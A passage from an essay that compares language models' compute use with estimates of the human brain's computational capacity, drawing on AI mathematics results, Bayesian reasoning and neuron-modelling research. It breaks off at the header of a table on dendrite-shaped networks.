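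Fluent writing alone now takes much less compute. The smallest model in Mistral AI's current family has 3 billion parameters, and the company says in its announcement, *Mistral 3*, that the family works in more than 40 languages. A model of this size needs 6×10^9 FLOP per token, or 2×10^10 FLOP/s at speaking pace. Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li showed in 2023 that even models with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained only on stories in a small child's vocabulary, could write several paragraphs of fluent and mostly grammatical English. Such a model would need less than 10^8 FLOP/s at speaking pace, though it has almost no knowledge beyond its stories.

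Since GPT-3, language models have therefore improved mainly in what their text achieves. Mathematics is a good place to measure this because mathematicians can check the answers. In mid-2024, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, but by the end of 2025 AI systems were solving problems meant only for top human experts. Liu (2026), a Stanford mathematician who also develops AI systems for proving theorems, describes this period in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad within the contest's time limits. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, which the organisers certified.

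Some of the 2026 results were new to mathematics. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians checked and explained the argument, and Liu writes that many consider it worthy of a top journal. In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial maps, which he found with the model Claude Fable 5. A proof-checking program verified the counterexample within a day. The two-dimensional case, which experts care about most, is still open.

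In August, OpenAI released its model Astra's solutions to ten open problems, all written in Lean. Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs, and its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step is valid. This means that people don't have to trust the model (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. None of the solutions had been peer reviewed, and researchers in the field suggested that some key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work.

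The largest release came in October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts based on about 4,000 attempted problems. About half were unverified when released. Within days OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu also lists claimed proofs announced on 20 November 2026 about the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes equations, two of the best-known open questions in mathematics. These claims are too new to count as evidence, and the comparison with the brain doesn't depend on them.

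Lean proofs also show what models can do as programmers, because a proof in Lean is code that either compiles or fails. Liu describes a proof of about 230,000 lines that a large group of OpenAI's agents (copies of a model that work on their own with software tools) produced in September. Lean's checker can confirm that this much code is consistent, but mathematicians disagreed about whether the proof's formal statement captured the intended problem.

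In most of these announcements, the companies don't say how much compute they used or how many attempts failed. The announcements show what models can achieve, but comparing models with the brain also requires knowing how much compute those achievements took.

### Carlsmith's three tasks

Carlsmith's examples of human tasks include solving an hour-long programming problem and spending a week reviewing a randomly selected submission to *Nature*, to the standard of an average reviewer. He also asks for a perfect score, within six hours, on new problems from the Putnam, a North American mathematics competition for undergraduates.

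Carlsmith notes that he chose the programming and reviewing tasks before GPT-3's results came out, so he didn't pick them to make language models look good or bad.

He never says which software problem he has in mind, but he cites an easier version from a survey of AI experts, which asks for clear Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard sorting method. Current models do this in seconds. For harder problems, Lean again offers some evidence. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam, asking for proofs in Lean. Working alone, the model failed on all twelve, even with 128 attempts at each. The researchers then put the same model inside a program that had it sketch a proof, split it into smaller steps, compile the code and fix the errors. With this program, the model solved all twelve in 822 minutes,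 an average of a little over an hour each.

Solving Lean problems is close to the programming task, but Lean problems are unusually well specified, and the compiler reports every mistake. Programmers often have to deal with vague requests and large amounts of existing code. Models can solve many complex programming problems, especially when they can test their own work, but there is no guarantee that they will solve every problem a good programmer would solve in an hour.

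The LEAP result also meets part of the Putnam task, but the problems were months old when the researchers published their result, and Carlsmith asked for new ones. The best test under exam conditions took place on the day of the competition, 6 December 2025. A Putnam official gave the company Axiom each half of the problems once that part of the exam had begun. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that its system AxiomProver solved eight of the twelve problems in Lean before the exam ended and the other four over the following days. This is the company's own account, but it published the proofs, so anyone can check them.

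Eight solutions are far more than most people manage. *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026), published by the MAA, which runs the exam, lists 4,335 participants, a median score of 2 out of 120 and a top score of 110. No student met Carlsmith's standard of a perfect score either. AxiomProver also had to do more than the students, because it had to write its proofs in Lean and they could use ordinary English. A fair comparison might count proofs that it had worked out but not yet managed to write in Lean.

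Other systems have come close on the same exam without the time limit. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) solved eleven problems within nine hours. *MechMath* (2026) also solved eleven, but failed to solve problem A5 within a limit of $100. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) solved eleven as well, but only three of the six problems from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students held after the training of all its models had ended. The Olympiad score may be lower because the models had already seen some of the Putnam material, or because the Olympiad problems were harder for the system.

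AxiomProver therefore came closest to the full Putnam task, solving eight of the twelve problems in the allotted time. Models have improved a great deal since, and a newer one may well solve all twelve. The next Putnam, in December 2026, will provide new problems to test this.

Peer review is harder to score. Carlsmith remarked that it was perhaps debatable whether GPT-3 could already do it, depending on one's opinion of peer review. Part of the job is finding mistakes, and the evidence that AI systems can do this is mixed. Liu describes a case in which three leading AI systems checked a number theory paper and found no errors in twelve rounds. OSVerify, a program Liu helped develop, found an error in the paper using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OSVerify, one agent proposes possible errors and another tests whether they are real. OSVerify also found mistakes in each of eleven OpenAI preprints.

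These cases all concern mathematics and come from someone with an interest in OSVerify's success. Most papers in *Nature* report experiments, and reviewers also judge whether the work is important, whether its methods are suitable and whether it overlooks earlier research. The evidence doesn't yet show that models match the average reviewer on a random submission to *Nature*, though they can do parts of a reviewer's job and sometimes catch errors that experts would miss.

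### Compute per task

The rates in the table above can mislead because a model may need many more tokens to solve a problem than a person needs words. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and many systems run several copies of a model at once. A model can therefore use few FLOP per token and still do an enormous amount of arithmetic on one problem.

AxiomProver took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens to produce a 652-line proof for problem A1 of the 2025 Putnam exam, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*. That is just over 1,000 tokens per second. If each token took at most 10^13 FLOP, the system ran at no more than about 10^16 FLOP/s and used at most 7×10^19 FLOP in total. Students have six hours for twelve problems, or half an hour per problem. In half an hour, a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would do about 2×10^18 FLOP, and one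 running at 10^21 FLOP/s would do about 2×10^24.

AxiomProver may therefore have used up to 40 times as much compute as a brain at Carlsmith's best guess, but at least 25,000 times less than a brain at 10^21 FLOP/s. *Seed-Prover 1.5* could use more, up to 40 days on an H20 chip per problem. The H20 peaks at about 1.5×10^14 FLOP/s in a common number format, so that is at most 5×10^20 FLOP, still thousands of times less than a brain would use at 10^21 FLOP/s.

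Models can use more compute on longer tasks, and Liu's comparisons suggest that the extra work can help. GPT-5.5 Pro didn't solve one combinatorics problem by itself, but a program called Danus, which runs GPT-5.5 as a group of agents that share their verified results, solved it in about five days. But spending more doesn't always lead to a correct answer. Scientific American reported that in a trial on ten research problems, a system that combined several models got six or seven right, but some of its wrong answers cost almost $1,000 each.

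The best evidence for a comparison with the brain is a trial with a fixed list of problems and a known budget. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe one that Epoch AI ran in 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose 68 open conjectures whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each had one attempt at proving or disproving each conjecture in Lean, without human help or internet access. An attempt ended when it reached $300 or 72 hours of working time.

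A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Astra disproved a conjecture about infinite graphs for $218 in 15 hours, and proved another about the prime factors of sums for $247 in 16 hours. Its failed attempts went over budget, costing $545 to $572, because Epoch AI's program had charged Astra at an older model's prices, which were about half of Astra's own. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at Astra's real prices, which ruled out a third solution that had cost $405.

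At 5×10^17 FLOP per dollar, each of the two solutions took about 10^20 FLOP, and Astra ran at roughly 2×10^15 FLOP/s during the work. That rate is about twice Carlsmith's best guess for the brain and about 500,000 times lower than 10^21 FLOP/s.

Nobody knows how long a mathematician would have needed for these two problems. We assume a working month of 160 hours, or about 6×10^5 seconds. That is probably too short for problems that had stayed open for decades, and a longer time would raise the human totals. The table compares the human compute for that month, and for the half hour spent on a Putnam problem, with the compute the AI systems used.

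| Task and assumed human time | AI system | FLOP used by the AI | Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | Brain at 10^21 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam problem A1, half an hour | AxiomProver | up to 7×10^19 | 2×10^18 | 2×10^24 |
| One Putnam problem, half an hour | Seed-Prover 1.5 | up to 5×10^20 | 2×10^18 | 2×10^24 |
| One Erdős problem, a working month | GPT-6 Astra, successful attempt | about 10^20 | 6×10^20 | 6×10^26 |
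| The same | GPT-6 Astra, including failures | about 5×10^21 | 6×10^20 | 6×10^26 |

The last row matters because Astra failed on 66 of the 68 conjectures, so counting only its successes makes it look too efficient. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000, based on $300 per attempt. That corresponds to 5×10^21 FLOP, about eight times what a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would do in the assumed month. Human mathematicians also fail, and the month doesn't include the time others spent on these problems without solving them.

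It is unclear from this evidence whether Astra needs more or less compute than a brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, because the answer depends on how one counts Astra's failures and how long a mathematician would take. Astra uses about 100,000 times less compute than a brain that runs at 10^21 FLOP/s, even when its failures are included.

Epoch AI made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which raised the number of conjectures that Astra had solved at least once to five. The newly solved ones included the oldest problem, a question about sets of whole numbers that Erdős posed in 1931. The cost varied widely even for a single conjecture. Astra solved the one about infinite graphs in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271 each time. It failed in all 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures.

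Together, these attempts cost more than $220,000, which buys about 10^23 FLOP at the assumed rate. A brain at 10^21 FLOP/s would do the same amount of arithmetic in under two minutes. If the estimate of FLOP per dollar were a hundred times too low, the brain would need about three hours.

Astra's score probably understates what it can do in mathematics, because it also had to write its proofs in Lean, which can take far more work than finding the argument. OpenAI's proof about unit distances was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Most of that code proves an established result that Lean's library did not yet contain.

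The list of open conjectures has also shrunk since the trial. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the trial's results page. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Without knowing how much compute OpenAI used for them, we can't tell whether its newer model needed less for each solution or simply used more.

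## Does doing a task with less compute show that the brain computes less?

Doing a task with less compute doesn't by itself show that the brain computes less, because two systems can do the same job with very different amounts of computation. The MOS 6502, a microprocessor that powered many home computers around 1980, is a useful example because engineers know exactly how it works. It has about 3,500 transistors and typically ran at a million clock cycles per second. Every instruction takes at least two cycles, so the chip can carry out at most 500,000 instructions per second. A program that simulates the chip by updating each transistor once per cycle has to make 3.5 billion updates per second, which is at least 7,000 updates for every instruction the chip carries out.

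Suppose the chip adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one after another, which takes about a thousand additions. Multiplying 1,000 by 1,001 and halving the result gives the same sum in two or three operations. This shortcut is no reason to lower an estimate of what the chip can do, or of the compute needed to simulate it.

Nobody understands the brain as well as engineers understand the 6502 microprocessor, and the brain's capacity would be hard to determine even with much better instruments. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502. They could observe and change anything in the chip, but the methods did not meaningfully describe how it processes information. This difficulty is one reason people look for indirect evidence about the brain, such as what language models can do.

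### What a model's success rules out

A claim that a task requires a certain amount of compute applies to every possible machine, so one machine that does the task with less refutes it, whether or not its methods resemble a person's.

The refutation applies only to the task in question. Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for any task the brain can perform, which depends on the most demanding task. If ninety-nine tasks out of a hundred need 10^13 FLOP/s and the last one needs 10^21, a machine that can do them all needs 10^21, no matter how many of the ninety-nine are shown to need less.

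Time matters too, because a machine can make up for a low rate of computation by working longer. If a model takes a year to solve a problem that people solve in an hour, it would have to run almost 9,000 times as fast to match them. For the mathematical results this correction is small. AxiomProver took 110 minutes on a competition problem for which students have about half an hour, so it would need less than four times its actual rate to match their time.

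In one respect, language models do more than the comparison requires. Carlsmith asks only that a system match one brain at a time, such as one that is good at physics or one that is good at writing novels, not that it be a "superbrain" that can do everything any human can do. A language model uses a single set of parameters for law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages, a combination that no one person has mastered.

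People who talk about computing power "equivalent" to the brain may mean something stricter. One version that Carlsmith distinguishes also requires that engineers be able to find the machine through some realistic process of training and design. Language models count against high estimates of this kind too, because companies found them by training. In this respect they are better evidence than a mathematical proof that some unknown efficient program exists.

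Another version adds that the machine must do the task in a similar way to the brain. A language model then can't refute an estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s, because a defender can reply that the model isn't similar enough. But, as Carlsmith points out, there is no obvious way to decide how much similarity to require. If the machine has to reproduce every ion channel, the requirement claim becomes an emulation claim.

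Language models have no direct bearing on emulation claims. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the real worm in a wide range of situations. An engineer could write a short program that steers a toy robot towards the source of a smell, much as the worm finds food. Even if the program worked perfectly, it would not help estimate the compute needed to simulate the worm's nervous system. It also would not show that a crude simulation is enough, because the robot's ability comes from the engineer's program, not the worm's wiring. Similarly, a language model gets its abilities from training, so its low compute use when running does not show that a brain could be simulated with little compute.

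### The pocket calculator

Capacity claims are the difficult case, because they involve the brain's efficiency as well as the model's compute. The relationship is simple:

brain's capacity = model's FLOP/s × excess ÷ share

The excess is how many times more computation the brain uses for the task than the model, and the share is the fraction of the brain's capacity used for the task. If a model matches people on the task using 10^15 FLOP/s, and the brain uses a tenth of its capacity for it, then a capacity of 10^21 FLOP/s implies an excess of 100,000. The question is whether an excess that large is plausible.

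The brain may use far more compute than a task requires. To multiply 47 by 86 in their heads, many people work out 40 × 80, 40 × 6, 7 × 80 and 7 × 6, then add the results. Including the carrying, this takes a dozen or so elementary steps and perhaps twenty seconds. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform 2×10^16 FLOP in that time, or more than 10^15 for each step. A pocket calculator needs only a handful of simple operations per step.

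Doing a task with less compute does not show that the brain computes less. If it did, this comparison would put the brain's capacity at a few operations per second. That is implausibly low, because the same brain is also seeing the room and keeping the body upright, and even a small image classifier needs billions of operations per second.

The objection is strong because the brain is so inefficient at arithmetic. Even if its capacity is only 10^15 FLOP/s, that is more than 10^14 times what multiplication needs. The brain could also be a million times less efficient than a machine at writing or programming, in which case its capacity could be 10^21 FLOP/s even though a model might match people at 10^15.

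Most people rarely practise multiplication, but computers also need little compute to beat people at tasks they have practised heavily. Chess grandmasters spend decades on their game and concentrate on it for hours, yet a phone with a good chess program beats them all with far less than 10^13 operations per second. Practice does help, as people who learn to calculate by picturing an abacus multiply much faster than others. Their neurons are no different in kind, so much of the excess must come from the method a brain has learned rather than from its cells.

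### Why language models are a better comparison

A language model is also very inefficient at multiplication. Mistral Large 3 needs about 8×10^10 FLOP per token, so if it writes out the steps for 47 × 86 in 60 tokens, it performs about 5×10^12 FLOP, or 4×10^11 for each elementary step. Estimating its capacity by comparing it with a calculator would give an extremely low figure, as it does for the brain, and for the model we know the figure is wrong.

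The calculator is efficient because its designers knew how to multiply and built circuits to do it. A language model learns its methods through training and has to use the same parameters for a sum as for a poem. The brain is also a general-purpose system that learns, so it probably wastes computation on arithmetic for some of the same reasons. Comparing the brain with a language model instead of a calculator cancels out much of this shared waste. On this multiplication, a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would use about 4,000 times as much compute as the model, whereas the calculator comparison gave a factor of more than 10^14.

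Language models also do many different tasks. A device that does one task with little compute may depend on a shortcut that works only for that task, but the brain is less likely to use a million times more compute than necessary for everything a language model does. Eric Drexler used this argument in 2019, before GPT-3. Carlsmith reports that Drexler compared the brain with systems for recognising images, transcribing speech and translating text, and concluded that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's "raw computation capacity". Drexler argued that otherwise many substantial mental tasks would each have to take up an implausibly small part of the brain's activity.

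This makes a very large excess less likely but does not rule it out, because the brain might use too much compute on all the tasks for the same reason. Suppose neurons are so unreliable that the brain needs a thousand of them to do the work of one reliable unit. Every task would then take a thousand times as much compute as necessary, and testing a hundred tasks would not provide a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

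It also matters which tasks people are good at. Humans have been talking for at least tens of thousands of years, and nearly every child learns to do it without lessons. If the brain is efficient at any task that language models do, conversation is a good candidate. Programming and advanced mathematics are much more recent, and few people become good at them. The brain may handle them more as it does mental arithmetic, by adapting machinery that evolved for other purposes. The most impressive achievements of language models, such as solving problems that had been open for decades, may therefore be weaker evidence about the brain's capacity than their ability to chat. But they are stronger evidence about how much compute a task requires, because solving a hard problem with little compute refutes a claim that fluent conversation would not.

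The answer also depends on what counts as capacity. Engineers can often remove a large share of the connections in a trained artificial network, or train a smaller network to imitate it, with little loss in performance. The same may be true of the brain. A computer chip's stated capacity includes every operation it can perform, even those that a badly written program wastes. By that standard, a claim about the brain's capacity could be true however little compute machines need for the same tasks. If only useful computation counts, the capacity excludes activity that could stop without affecting what a person does. Operations that contribute to the result in a roundabout way would still count, as would each of the thousand additions the 6502 performs when it sums the numbers up to 1,000.

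### How efficient is the brain?

Drawing conclusions about the brain's capacity from language models therefore requires some evidence of how efficient the brain is. Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient on some tasks, using most of its resources. He was considering a broad range of tasks and useful performance on the full range of inputs that a brain might encounter. A model that usually does well but fails on unusual inputs does not meet that standard.

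If Christiano is right, anyone who believes the brain's capacity is 10^21 FLOP/s must also believe that some task requires a machine to use close to 10^21 FLOP/s. So far, no such task is known. Each time a model learns to do a task at 10^15 FLOP/s, that task is ruled out, and it becomes harder to defend the view that the brain has both high capacity and high efficiency.

But Christiano's expectation concerns some tasks, which may not be the ones that language models perform. The brain might be close to optimal at controlling the hands or finding its way through a forest, and very inefficient at writing essays. In that case, a model that writes essays with little compute would be no evidence against a capacity of 10^21. To use it as evidence, we have to assume that the brain is also reasonably efficient at the tasks the model does. That premise is stronger than Christiano's, and nobody has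 tested it.

The usual argument for an efficient brain is that it uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what the body uses at rest, so natural selection should have favoured brains that waste less. But selection can have acted only on abilities that mattered to our ancestors' survival and reproduction, and it favours lower energy use rather than fewer operations. If an extra operation takes a cell almost no energy, there is little pressure to avoid it.

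Carlsmith cites Laughlin and colleagues (1998), who estimated that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times as much energy as the thermodynamic minimum for the information they handle. At that minimum, the brain's 20 watts would power about 10^22 elementary operations per second. Dividing by 10^5 to 10^8 gives 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, which is close to Carlsmith's own range.

This calculation is very rough, because Laughlin and his colleagues based their estimate on cells in the eye of a blowfly, and an elementary operation on one bit is much less computation than a FLOP. Still, it gives a reason to doubt a capacity of 10^21, and the calculator objection does not affect that reason because it does not depend on language models. Even if each FLOP used no more energy than a single bit operation, a brain with that capacity would have to run within about a factor of ten of the thermodynamic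 minimum.

### Bayes' rule with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumed efficiency. It gives the probability of a hypothesis H after someone has seen some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ P(E)

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and P(E | H) is how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, the sum of P(H) × P(E | H) over all the hypotheses.

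Here the hypotheses are that the brain's capacity is 10^15, 10^18 or 10^21 FLOP/s. The evidence is that developers have built a model that does a wide range of human mental work at 10^15 FLOP/s or less. The probabilities in this example are invented. Someone starts 50% confident in 10^15, 30% in 10^18 and 20% in 10^21. If the capacity is 10^15, they think there was a 50% chance that such a model would exist by now, since developers might have failed to find the right software even with good enough hardware.

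If the brain is efficient, a machine is unlikely to manage with a thousandth of the brain's computation, so the chance of seeing such a model falls to 5% for a capacity of 10^18 and 0.5% for 10^21. If brains are often very wasteful, a large saving is less surprising, and the chance falls only to 40% and 30% respectively.

| Brain's capacity | Belief before | Chance of such a model if the brain is efficient | Belief after | Chance of such a model if the brain is wasteful | Belief after |
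|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 50% | 50% | 94% | 50% | 58% |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 30% | 5% | 6% | 40% | 28% |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | 20% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 30% | 14% |

For the bottom row, assuming an efficient brain, the three products of belief and chance are 0.25, 0.015 and 0.001, which add up to 0.266. Dividing 0.001 by 0.266 gives 0.4%. The same model cuts belief in 10^21 by a factor of about fifty under this assumption, but by less than a third under the other.

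Most people are unsure how efficient the brain is. Someone who gives each assumption a 50% chance ends up with 72% for 10^15, 19% for 10^18 and 9% for 10^21. The probability they give to brains being wasteful also rises from 50% to 62%, because a language model that needs little compute is more likely if brains waste a lot. Surprise at language models can therefore be partly a reason to think the brain's methods are less efficient, rather than that its capacity is lower.

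By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely under every hypothesis leaves their probabilities unchanged. The number of steps in a multiplication follows from arithmetic, so a calculator that multiplies with little compute is equally likely whether the brain's capacity is 10^15 or 10^21 FLOP/s, and is not evidence for either figure. The same goes for claims about the compute needed to emulate a brain, since the compute needed to simulate a neuron's chemistry has no obvious effect on whether a language model can write a program. But a claim that the task requires more than 10^15 FLOP/s implies that no model can do it with less, so observing a model that does reduces the claim's probability to zero.

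Two mistakes are easy to make with this method. One is to treat every new task as independent evidence. If each of five tasks favoured 10^15 FLOP/s over 10^21 by a factor of ten, multiplying would give a factor of 100,000. But if the brain is inefficient at all five for the same reason, the true factor may be not much more than ten. The other mistake is to start from the wrong probabilities, such as Carlsmith's figure of less than 10% for 10^21 FLOP/s. That figure is about what a machine requires, and someone could accept it and still think it quite likely that the brain itself computes that much.

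### Is the resemblance to GPT-3 a coincidence?

A 2023 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum, shows how quickly people confuse these claims. It began when someone asked in a post whether it was a coincidence that GPT-3 needed roughly as much compute as an emulation of the human brain. The post put GPT-3's compute at about 10^15 operations per second for running and up to 10^30 for training, and compared this range with Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for emulating a brain.

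The range came partly from confusing a total with a rate. GPT-3's training took about 3×10^23 FLOP in total, but the post treated a figure of 10^23 as a rate and multiplied it by the months of training. The figure of 10^15 for running the model was also too high for the purpose, and seems to be the compute needed to process about a thousand tokens at once. One reply added that fifteen orders of magnitude is not a narrow range, since the speed of light is within eight orders of magnitude of the speed of a car.

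The most substantial reply dealt with capacity instead of emulation. *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem* (Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel), a quantum physics paper that proposes an experiment with a human-level AI, cites this reply and identifies its author as Paul Christiano. He estimated that GPT-3 uses about 10^12 FLOP per token and assumed that a person writes one token per second. He considered 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s plausible for the brain, which is 100 to 1,000 times what GPT-3 uses at that rate.

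Christiano counted about 4 FLOP per parameter for each token instead of the usual 2. Using 2 widens the gap to between 300 and 3,000 times. Assuming the pace of speech instead of one token per second narrows it again to about what he gave. Neither correction matters much, because estimates for the brain differ by many orders of magnitude.

He estimates only the brain's "productive" computation, which excludes any that contributes nothing to the result. This makes the comparison with a model more sensible, but someone who believes the brain has a capacity of 10^21 can accept his estimate and say that the rest of the brain's computation is unproductive. They would then disagree with him about what to count, and a comparison with language models could not settle that disagreement.

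Christiano did not think the resemblance was a coincidence. GPT-3 attracted attention because it was beginning to show human-like abilities, and he was not surprised that this happened at around human levels of compute. He wrote that in 2017, before he saw GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, he had given this about a 50% chance, and that he had since become considerably more confident. A prediction made in advance is better evidence than a pattern noticed afterwards, but we have only his later account of this one.

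Another commenter called both sets of figures "incredibly noisy/mistaken" and suggested 10^12 to 10^17 FLOP/s for GPT-3 and 10^15 to 10^26 for a human. With these ranges, the brain could compute a hundred times less than GPT-3 or 10^14 times more, so they hardly establish that the two are similar. The ranges are wide partly because nobody knows how much human thinking corresponds to one token. A model can read thousands of words at once, which no person can, but it writes only one token at a time. Even this commenter thought that human-like thinking with neural networks probably takes a non-negligible fraction of the brain's compute.

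Christiano also wrote that "biological anchors", forecasts of AI progress based on comparisons with brains, had been a pretty good guide compared with what one might have expected. The earliest well-known forecasts of this kind came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 scaled up from the retina to estimate that the brain performs about 10^14 calculations per second. He later forecast that the first sub-human AI systems would appear in the 2020s, and Gwern Branwen wrote in his essay on the *scaling hypothesis* that these later forecasts "are holding up".

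Moravec's success is some evidence against very high estimates of the compute machines need. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, using 10^21 operations per second instead of 10^14 would have made his forecast date about 35 years later. But he was forecasting when machines would have certain abilities, and that forecast could have come true even if the brain performs 10^21 operations per second and wastes most of them.

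In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy made a more detailed forecast of when developers would be able to afford the training compute for AI as capable as people, using the human brain as one of several reference points. Her central estimate was in the 2050s. The 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that her reference points have held up well but that the date now looks about twenty years too late, mainly because she underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but in later data the improvement was about threefold a year. Updated with more recent growth figures, her model gives 2030.

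Even if the 2030 forecast turns out to be right, it will be weak evidence about how much the brain computes. The essay estimates that compute and efficiency together grow by a factor of 10.7 per year, and at that rate a millionfold increase takes less than six years. If training compute rose in proportion to the brain estimate, replacing 10^15 with 10^21 would therefore move the forecast only from 2030 to about 2036, and other errors in the model could easily be as large.

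Better algorithms also make it hard to conclude much from a similarity between a model's compute and the brain's in any particular year. Fluent prose now takes almost sixty times less compute per token than it did with GPT-3. The brain has not changed, so the gap between it and the fluent model that uses the least compute has grown by the same factor.

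## Does the complexity of a single neuron do useful work for the brain?

The estimate of 2×10^21 FLOP/s for a whole brain comes from a seven-layer network that imitates one simulated rat neuron. The estimate is evidence about the brain's capacity only if that neuron's complexity helps a brain to think. Most of the complexity might make no difference to what an animal or a person can do, in which case the estimate is only of the compute needed to copy neurons. A language model that runs on little compute is compatible with either possibility, so the evidence has to come from research on neurons.

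### Predicting a cell and using it

Predicting a system is different from using it to compute. In Carlsmith's example, forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but the hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work, because there is no way to give it a problem, adjust it until it produces the right answers and then read them off.

A neuron's complexity is more likely to be useful than a hurricane's, because a neuron passes its output to other cells, learning changes its synapses, and natural selection has shaped it. But its complicated response helps the brain only if learning or evolution can fit that response to a task, and if other cells react to the resulting differences in its output. Training a network to imitate a neuron tests neither condition, especially when the neuron receives random input, as in the experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues.

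Recent claims about human neurons rely on the same kind of measurement. In 2026, Ido Aizenbud and colleagues, including Beniaguev, Segev and London, published a "Functional Complexity Index" for single neurons. According to PsyPost's *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, they took detailed models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells and trained an artificial network to imitate each one. The worse the network did, the higher the cell's index. The formula, from the group's page *FCI neuron TCNs*, is

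index = log10(1000 × (1 − score)) ÷ log10(1000 × (1 − 0.9)).

The score is the measure Beniaguev used, the chance that the network rates a millisecond with a spike higher than one without. A score of 0.999 gives an index of 0, a score of 0.99 gives 0.5, and a score of 0.9 gives 1. The network therefore makes ten times as many ranking errors for a cell with an index of 1 as for a cell with an index of 0.5, but this doesn't mean that the first cell does ten times as much computing, or even twice as much.

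The human cells were harder to imitate. The review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* attributes this to their larger, more branched dendrites and to a sharper response at their NMDA receptors, the proteins that also made the rat cell hard to imitate. Another review, *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, gives an average total dendrite length of 11.6 millimetres for human pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3, compared with 5.5 millimetres for rodent ones.

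The AlphaGalileo press release, *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell*, presents the finding as a possible explanation of human cognitive abilities. The measurement shows only that human cells are harder to predict. Nobody has shown that a brain with human wiring and rat-like neurons would think less well.

Electrical recordings from layer 5 neurons show that the far ends of human dendrites excite the cell body less than those of rats do, even during a dendritic spike, according to *Enhanced Dendritic Compartmentalization in Human Cortical Neurons* (2018). A branch with little influence on the cell body may contribute little to the cell's output, however complicated its own behaviour. But electrical isolation might let each branch carry out a separate calculation, which would make the cell more powerful.

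### What dendrites can compute

The best case for useful complexity starts with dendritic spikes, which are surges of voltage in a neuron's branches. Several inputs close together on one branch can set off a spike that the same inputs would not cause if they were spread out, so the neuron can respond to particular combinations of inputs. In the simplest model, the point neuron, location makes no difference because the model adds up all the inputs and applies a threshold.

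Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003) simulated a whole pyramidal cell from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and activated dozens of its synapses in many arrangements. A simple formula predicted how fast the cell fired. In this formula, which is a two-layer artificial neural network, each of the cell's several dozen thin outer branches adds up its own inputs and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve. The cell body then adds up the branches' outputs and applies a final threshold. This finding supports the view that a neuron computes more than a point neuron does, but it also suggests that the difference amounts to a few dozen extra units. The formula predicts only average firing rates, whereas Beniaguev's group tried to predict individual spikes to the millisecond, which is much harder.

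Gidon and colleagues (2020) found a new kind of dendritic spike in human neurons, using slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients. Most spikes are all-or-nothing, but these were largest when the stimulus just reached the threshold and shrank as it grew stronger. A branch with such spikes can respond to either of two inputs alone and stay quiet when both arrive, a function called "exclusive or", or XOR. A point neuron can't compute XOR, because if each input is enough to make it fire, the two together are more than enough.

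It is surprising that a single dendrite could solve XOR, the standard textbook example of a problem that needs a network with more than one layer. But two artificial units feeding a third can solve it with only nine parameters and about 15 FLOP. The finding therefore extends the kinds of function a neuron might compute without showing that it does a lot of computation.

Jones and Kording (2020), in *Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?*, tested harder tasks. They built an artificial network in the shape of a dendritic tree rather than a detailed simulation of a cell. Each unit receives only two inputs and passes its result towards the root. They trained the network to tell apart two classes of image. From each of seven image collections, they chose the pair of classes that was hardest for a linear classifier, their stand-in for a point neuron, to separate. For handwritten digits, this pair was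 3 and 5.

| Model | Digits 3 and 5 | Letters E and H | Hardest pair of photographed objects (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
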